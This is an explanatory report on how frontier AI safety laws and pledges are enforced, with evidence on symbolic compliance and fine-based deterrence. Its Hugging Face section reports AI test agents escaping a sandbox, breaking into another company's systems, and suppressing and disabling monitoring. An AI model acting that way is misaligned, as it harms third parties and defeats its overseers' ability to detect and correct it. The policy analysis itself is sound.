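# Real and Symbolic Enforcement of AI Rules: False Safety Claims, the Power to Halt, and Independent Audits with Access

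## AI safety rules and the bodies that enforce them

AI safety rules set out what the companies that build the most capable AI models must do to keep those models from causing severe harm. They include promises that companies publish about themselves and statutes backed by fines. Nearly all of the rules are new, and several of the offices that will enforce them are even newer. California's law, the first of three by American states, took effect on January 1, 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its own rules on these models in August 2026.

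### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Courts need a more precise definition than "most capable", so legislators have based theirs on computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois use both thresholds too. New York's count includes the computing used in later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement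 learning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union set lower thresholds. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, basic duties begin at 10²³ operations and the heaviest at 10²⁵, and the Commission's AI Office can designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and concludes from them that the American thresholds would reach only OpenAI and xAI. That count appears too low, because The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists Anthropic among the companies that must register with the state. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, he warned that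 smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones.

The central document in almost all of these regimes is the safety framework, in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical entry names a capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, the test result that would count as reaching the danger threshold, and the safeguards required before release. Other parts cover the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned), incident response, and who inside the company makes decisions. Illinois requires a framework to address ten topics, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

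The three states aim these documents at "catastrophic risk", which they define almost identically as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The EU's list is longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

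In all three states, the developer writes its own framework. The state names the topics and the company sets the thresholds and safeguards, so two companies can both comply while meeting quite different standards. The quality has been uneven. CSIS quotes a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale biological or cyber attacks.

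### Kinds of rule, from promise to licence

The weakest kind of rule is a promise that a company makes on its own, because the company can later change it. Developers published safety frameworks of this kind before any law required them.

A signed accord adds other parties and some embarrassment for any company that breaks it. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. A tracker that CSIS cites has since graded the signatories, giving Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. The latest such accord is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce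 it in court, though the accord's text leaves open that legislators may later write its measures into law.

Disclosure laws require a developer to publish its framework, report on its models before release and tell the state about serious incidents, but they leave most safety decisions to the company. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that an AI system causes. Supporters see this restraint as a merit. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and Brookings describes California's approach as a way to gather the evidence that later regulation will need. The argument is good as long as the disclosures are accurate and somebody uses them.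 CSIS is less enthusiastic and calls the measures everyone agrees on a minimum common denominator.

A law with substantive duties requires the developer to address the danger as well as describe it. The EU AI Act requires developers in its top tier to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company that declines to sign the code is still bound by the duties and has to show compliance some other way. Illinois's law falls between this kind and the previous one because it adds compulsory outside audits to disclosure requirements. S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have gone further than the EU by imposing obligations on companies that rent out computing power and requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

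Under a licence, the strongest kind of rule, a developer may not proceed until an authority approves. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under the other kinds of rule the authority has to show that something went wrong. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, but no regime in the table below requires a licence. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the US National Economic Council, then spoke of a process close to licensing, in which models reach the public after developers have proven them safe. The executive order that President Trump signed in June allows for federal vetting of up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that participation is voluntary.

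American legislators have so far passed moderate versions of AI safety bills and dropped the stricter ones. CSIS observes that the bills that became law mirror what the industry already did. This made them possible to pass, but it also means that a developer may be able to comply without changing much.

### The main regimes in December 2026

In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, administers the RAISE Act and enforces some provisions, while the attorney general enforces others, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In Illinois, the attorney general has exclusive enforcement power, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and the state's emergency management agency runs the scheme. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers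 from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the start of EU enforcement to August 2, 2026.

| Regime | Covers | Enforcer | Date of effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations or by designation | AI Office of the European Commission | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | CSIS; Mätzler |
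| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models with a connection to New York | DIGIT and attorney general | January 1, 2027 | National Law Review; Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Attorney general | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Latham & Watkins |
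| White House Accord | Six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | None | Signed September 29, 2026 | Mascellino; Hindustan Times |

Only the rules in the first two rows are binding today. The American rules could change quickly because all three state laws let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as substantially equivalent. The National Law Review lists a bill that would create a federal standard, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026.

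### The intrusion into Hugging Face

One incident has tested nearly all of these rules and enforcement bodies at once. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models for other developers. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox, an environment that should have had no outside connection, but they reached the internet anyway. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says no human directed them.

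OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days after it ended, according to the dates in OpenAI's August technical report. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It later described the attack as a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

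OpenAI accepts that its agents did this, but whether the company broke any law is in dispute. California sued over the incident in November, and its claims are still allegations.

### Five steps from rule to correction

A rule changes an unwilling developer's conduct only if it covers that conduct, someone detects the breach, an authority finds on evidence that the rule was broken, a consequence follows, and the developer then corrects the conduct.

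A breach is corrected only if all five of these steps work, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each step works 80 percent of the time, about 33 percent of breaches are corrected (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If detection works only 10 percent of the time and the other steps stay at 80 percent, the figure falls to about 4 percent. Making the consequence certain would then raise it to about 5 percent, and making every step except detection perfect would raise it only to 10 percent. This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not, since a developer that fears a heavy penalty has a reason to report less. Even so, the share of breaches corrected cannot exceed the share detected, and if any step fails completely, no breaches are corrected.

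The Hugging Face case raised the question of whether the EU AI Act applied at all, because the models were under test and not on sale. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. No court has confirmed that reading. If it is right, the rules do not cover a dangerous test that stays contained only by luck. Coverage is also uncertain in California, where "critical safety incidents" include loss of control that causes death or injury, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Whether an intrusion that hurts nobody qualifies depends on what the agents did to escape notice.

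Detection currently looks like the weakest step. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but the period starts only when the developer discovers it, and in the July incident the victim discovered it first. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, said in November that Brussels had received incident reports but still lacked the overall picture, because companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. She told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that this is the company's own count and does not mean 80 confirmed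 attacks. It is also the only count the state has described, and it can include only the cases that OpenAI caught.

The public bodies are small compared with the companies they oversee. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September, a little over three months before the law it administers takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Tips from insiders may partly make up for the small staffs. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. New York's attorney general set up a dedicated AI unit in November and is encouraging complaints from AI industry employees (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*).

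More than four months after the intrusion, neither the Commission nor a California court had announced a finding that OpenAI broke a rule. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, and the companies replied. In early November it then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and investigations can follow.

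Consequences are only possibilities until there is a finding. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the AI Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). New York may act against a developer that fails to register, but a spokesperson would not say how. The Accord provides for no consequences, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor either.

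A company may decide to repair what went wrong without any of the earlier steps. OpenAI says it has done so, with stronger safeguards, more isolated test environments and published technical and independent reports. The attorney general is not persuaded, because OpenAI itself disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He is asking for both money and a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, since a company can pay a penalty and go on testing as before.

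## The difference between symbolic compliance and enforcement

Symbolic compliance occurs when a company sets up the policies, committees and reports that a rule requires but makes its real decisions without them, so its conduct doesn't change. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of how companies handle the fairness, safety and transparency of their AI systems, defines it as adopting governance structures that satisfy regulators "without materially altering underlying practices or risk outcomes". Performative enforcement is official action that shows oversight but gives the company no reason to act differently, such as a formal request for information that nobody follows up. Under binding enforcement, the authority is likely to discover a breach and impose a penalty that outweighs what the company gained, whether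 or not the company consents.

Outsiders often struggle to tell symbolic from real compliance because both produce the same documents. Two developers may publish identical safety frameworks even though only one would hold back a model when a test goes badly.

### Decoupling, symbolic structures and audit ritual

The idea comes from the sociology of organizations. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt some departments and procedures for the legitimacy they bring, even when they do little for the work. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum looks like a proper school to parents and funders, even if nobody checks what happens in the classroom. Formal structures can also get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They do this mostly by avoiding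 close inspection and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith, so nobody has to lie. At an AI developer, decoupling might mean that a safety team sincerely writes risk thresholds while a product team sets the release date without consulting it.

Lauren Edelman applied this idea to law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but did not spell out how employers had to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures. These showed attention to the law, but an employer could have all of them and still discriminate.

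Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), analyzed about a thousand federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted the structures as compliance without asking whether they worked. The Supreme Court moved partly in the same direction in two 1998 cases, Faragher v. City of Boca Raton and Burlington Industries v. Ellerth. It gave employers a defense against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Employers usually try to show reasonable care by pointing to a policy and a complaints procedure. Deng and colleagues note that the legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy law.

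This matters for AI because developers write their own safety frameworks. If a court decides what a careful developer would have done, it may look at what most frameworks contain, and so judge the industry by a standard the industry wrote.

Some structures, however, do change outcomes. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity measures raised the share of women and Black employees in management. Diversity training did little. Measures that made particular people responsible for results, such as a dedicated staff position or a task force, had the broadest effect. We therefore can't tell from an organization chart alone whether a structure is symbolic. Whether someone has to answer for the outcome seems to matter a good deal.

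Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that outside audits can also be symbolic. Power, an accounting scholar, studied how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors can seldom re-examine the work, so they check whether the organization has its own control procedures and whether its records show that staff followed them. Organizations respond by producing records that suit the auditors. Power called this a ritual of verification, which reassures outsiders whether or not it uncovers much. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its safety framework without finding out whether those tests could detect the danger.

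### The counterfactual test

We can look beyond a company's documents by asking what it would do differently without the rule. If Y₁ is the company's conduct with the rule and Y₀ is its conduct without it, the effect of the rule is Y₁ − Y₀.

Compliance rates do not measure this difference. Suppose all ten developers in a market already test their models for biological risks when a new law requires it. Compliance is 100 percent and the effect is zero. If only two of the ten obey some other law, but those two would otherwise have released a dangerous model, compliance is 20 percent and the effect is large. The Y in the formula must also be the conduct the rule targets. If California repealed its law and developers stopped publishing frameworks but kept testing exactly as before, that would show the law had affected publishing but not testing.

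Nobody can observe Y₀ directly, so researchers estimate it by comparing companies under the rule with similar companies outside it, or the same companies before and after it took effect. Where neither comparison is possible, the next best evidence is a costly act the company would not have chosen on its own, such as a delayed release. This evidence is weaker because companies delay releases for many reasons.

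An older rule mattered if a company would have acted differently had the rule never existed. Asking whether the company would change its conduct if the rule vanished tomorrow can miss this effect. A company may build a safety team because of a law, for example, and then keep the team out of habit after repeal.

Another test is what would change if the authorities enforced the rule perfectly. An under-enforced rule demands something real that companies neglect because nobody checks, so more inspectors would change their conduct. They would change nothing under a purely symbolic rule, because companies already do all that it asks. Some disappointing rules are therefore weak rather than symbolic, such as a disclosure law that makes a developer report a few incidents it would otherwise have kept quiet. The New York and Illinois laws are too new for anyone to measure their results. A voluntary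 rule can also affect conduct without a legal penalty, since customers, staff or the fear of legislation may lead a company to follow it.

### Self-regulation by polluting industries

The best-known measurement of a voluntary program comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and related matters. In its first decade the program did not require outside verification and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

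*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner. King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from industrial plants, covering roughly 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

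The worst polluters may have joined for cover. They may instead have joined because they had the most to fix, but then one would expect faster improvement afterwards. If Responsible Care raised standards across the whole industry, non-members improved partly because of it, and comparing them with members understates its effect. Routine emissions are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal. Still, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that participation raised plants' toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. The association has since made outside certification a requirement.

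Self-regulation does sometimes work. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tried to establish when by studying American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had formally committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities followed through.

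Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which suggests that pressure to sign does more to get signatures than to bring about reform. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their word. The researchers could not randomly assign facilities to different levels of inspection, so the results are correlations with statistical controls. They concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own willingness to do the right thing but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The finding about facilities with poor records is the most awkward one for voluntary AI rules, because the developers that most need to change may be the least likely to honor a pledge.

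### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144 is a test case closer to AI safety because it requires independent audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people in New York City must commission an audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how the tool scores or selects people of different races and sexes. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), the first large survey of how employers responded, reports that no jurisdiction had previously required such audits.

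For that survey, 155 students at Cornell University searched the public pages of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found, the researchers counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that then had jobs open in the city, 14 had published an audit.

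These figures do not mean that 95 percent of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its tool qualifies, so two employers with identical software can reach opposite answers by describing their hiring process differently. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is withholding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers on their behalf, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

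In one of the other replies, a company said that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. This is the clearest case in the survey of the law changing what an employer did, and a count of published audits would have missed it.

The audits that employers did publish mostly show good results. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a tool deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below that line. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took its report down, and the archived copy shows two ratios below the line. *Null Compliance*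 offers a plausible explanation. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, so a lawyer might well advise that risking a fine for not publishing would be cheaper.

The survey has limits. It took place only months after the law came into force, it mostly sampled companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

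Enforcement was a separate failure. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depended on complaints, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called the department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the Comptroller found the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive checking, and that the department has agreed to adopt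 most of the recommendations.

Those reforms should help. If Local Law 144 were perfectly enforced, more employers would publish audits, and some would then face lawsuits or drop a tool that performed badly. But an employer could still escape the law by giving the tool's score slightly less weight, and more inspectors could not prevent this because the rules allow it. The frontier AI laws are better designed in this respect, because a developer cannot easily redescribe its computing power or its revenue. The developer still has discretion, though, over which test results count as dangerous.

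### Responsible-AI work inside companies

Deng and colleagues show how such rules work inside companies. In studies published before about 2022, staff who tested a system for bias or documented its flaws usually did so on their own initiative. Since then companies have made a real change in how they organize this work by creating specialist jobs, review committees and routine checklists, and a few have made the quality of documentation part of employees' performance targets.

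It is much less clear that the work affects which products a company releases. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give it lower priority than building and launching AI systems. Employees told researchers they had too few people and too little time to do more than superficial checks, and some feared their efforts were turning into box-ticking. In finance, healthcare and hiring, where laws on discrimination and privacy already apply, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Internal review boards were rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority. These findings fit Meyer and Rowan's account of organizations that adopt formal structures without changing how they work.

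The review also contains the best evidence that rules can work before anyone enforces them. Employees repeatedly described using a coming law, such as the EU AI Act, to win budget and staff for safety work that managers had treated as optional. A rule can therefore pass the counterfactual test before it comes into force. The review has no evidence on how long the effect lasts if the law comes into force and nobody enforces it.

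Most of this evidence is testimony. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments, so the review can show what employees believe about their companies but not how much harm the new structures prevented. The literature search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies concern older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to do this work at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They say only that the risk of symbolic compliance may already be emerging. They advise legislators to demand fewer exhaustive reports and to make companies justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found.

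### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good candidate for the test because its text consists almost entirely of structures. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it runs to one page plus a page of signatures. The four layers of control, as Mascellino lists them, are:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
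2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company makes repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They said they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

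Business Standard reported that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The first description is fair, if limited. The second is an overstatement because, unlike people bound by a constitution, the Accord's signatories are free to leave. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos among the White House guests who did not sign.

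The wording of the commitments may be a bigger weakness than the missing penalties, which get most of the attention. The internal team and the outside auditor are to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A developer with lax controls would therefore pass if they worked as designed. Power described this kind of audit, in which the auditor checks a system of control but nobody sets the level of safety it must reach. The signatories' future standards may fill this gap, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not yet even define who qualifies as an independent auditor.

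If the Accord vanished, the six companies would probably do very little differently on the first two layers. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, and that President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with a similar group of companies in 2023. California's law already requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework. The outside auditor and the board committee could make more of a difference. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, so a developer that hires an auditor for the Accord by the end of 2026 will do so a year before that law requires it.

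There is little evidence so far of changed conduct. On December 3, officials met the signatories to set a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. The dates improve on the original text because outsiders can check whether the companies meet them, but a company could meet them all without changing how it trains or tests its models. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a release or stopping a test because its new auditor or committee objected.

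Short and Toffel's results suggest mixed prospects for the Accord. The companies signed without an explicit threat of sanctions from the president, who opposes new AI rules, and that counts in the Accord's favor. But the federal officials who arranged it don't provide the close surveillance that led companies to keep such commitments. Others may provide some of it, since Crowell & Moring describe state attorneys general, federal agencies, congressional committees and private plaintiffs as increasingly aggressive in investigating AI companies. The Accord is only two months old, so it is too early to call it symbolic on the evidence, but its design would allow a company that already had controls of its own to comply only symbolically.

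### The case for soft rules

There is a serious case for soft rules, meaning standards and pledges without legal force. Companies can agree on a standard in weeks, while a legislature may take years. Soft rules can also shape later judgments about what is reasonable. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in the argument, but Deng and colleagues also found companies building the same framework into their internal procedures without being obliged to.

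Soft rules can also make it easier to pass laws. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress includes many of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring, and the state laws of the past two years followed the voluntary commitments of 2023. It is hard to say how much credit the commitments deserve, because models also became far more powerful in those years and the recent break-ins by AI agents alarmed legislators. But a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to fight a bill that requires one.

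But a pledge may also satisfy legislators who would otherwise have passed a law, and it should then be compared with the law it displaced. If the Accord took enough pressure off Congress to stop a stronger law, it could leave the public worse protected even if all six companies kept every promise. There is no good way yet to measure whether a pledge has this effect.

Joint standards also carry a legal risk that statutes avoid. Competitors who meet to agree on how to develop their products may violate antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A cautious company might therefore keep the shared standards vague.

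A company's public promise can still acquire legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, already acts against companies that make deceptive claims about their AI products, as BBB National Programs notes. A company that falsely tells customers it has a working control may face action over that claim, even if no law required the control. Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, which is one reason for the Accord's forthcoming standards to include numbers and named tests.

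Edelman's research gives a reason for caution about supporters' hope that courts will borrow from voluntary standards when deciding what reasonable care means. She showed that courts did something very similar with equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Whether this helped depended on what the judges asked. A judge who asks only whether a developer had a board safety committee will reward the developer for creating one. If the judge also asks what the committee knew, what it recommended and whether the company listened, the developer has a reason to give the committee some power.

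## When a penalty changes what a company does

A company with no interest in safety will still follow a safety rule if breaking it costs more than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker put this idea in mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version, g is the gain from a breach, F is the sanction, and p is the probability that the offender ends up paying it. The rule deters the breach when

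p × F > g

This version assumes that a company cares only about the average result, so a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion weighs as much as a certain loss of $100 million.

### A gain of $100 million

Suppose a developer can gain $100 million by releasing a model before it has finished the tests in its safety framework. The figure is invented, but it is not large for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, which takes in about $190 million a day. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer still gains $99 million even when it is certain to be fined, so better detection cannot make the breach unprofitable. If the fine is $2.1 billion, the breach loses money on average once the chance of being fined exceeds 100/2,100, or about 4.8 percent.

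Under Becker's formula, a government can save on inspectors by raising fines, since doubling F has the same effect as doubling p. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a fine that arrives after years of appeals deters less than an immediate one. If the developer discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a four-year delay raises the probability needed to deter it from 4.8 to about 7 percent. The executives who choose the release date may also have left the company by then, leaving the shareholders to pay.

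Courts sometimes also take away the gain, which lawyers call disgorgement. The condition then becomes p × (F + g) > g. Even then, with a $1 million fine on top, the developer in the example would still profit on average unless p exceeded 99 percent. If p were 50 percent, the fine would have to exceed the gain to meet the condition.

A government can also try to lower g, the company's gain from breaking the rule. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will soon run evaluations, compile transparency reports and monitor incidents cheaply, so a company will save less by skipping this work. Those savings can be large today, and the paper cites an official estimate that initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law cost about $55 billion. But cheaper compliance does not reduce the profit from beating a competitor to market,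 which is probably the greater temptation for a frontier developer.

### The maximum fines

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about risk or its framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A smaller company that trains a model above the law's threshold also has duties under the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it.

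Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks may encourage them to write vague ones, unless the attorney general also challenges vague frameworks as non-compliant. A developer that promises ten specific tests can be fined for skipping any of them, so it has a reason to promise only "appropriate testing", which is much harder to violate.

New York and Illinois set higher penalties for repeated breaches. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same limits and also applies them to companies that fail to commission the required audit. Illinois also charges $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, for operating without a current disclosure statement.

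The EU limit on fines rises with a company's turnover, but it lags when the company grows quickly. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The $2.1 billion fine in the example is therefore the maximum for a company with $70 billion in turnover that year. If turnover that year was $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million and the necessary probability rises to about 17 percent, even if the company has since tripled in size.

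California is also using an older consumer statute, the Unfair Competition Law, in its suit against OpenAI. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Violations needed to exceed a $100 million gain, if every fine is certain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 101 | California Legislature |
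| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 35 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 35 | Illinois General Assembly |
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation and defendant | 40,001 with one defendant | IBTimes UK |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 1, at $70 billion in turnover | European Commission |

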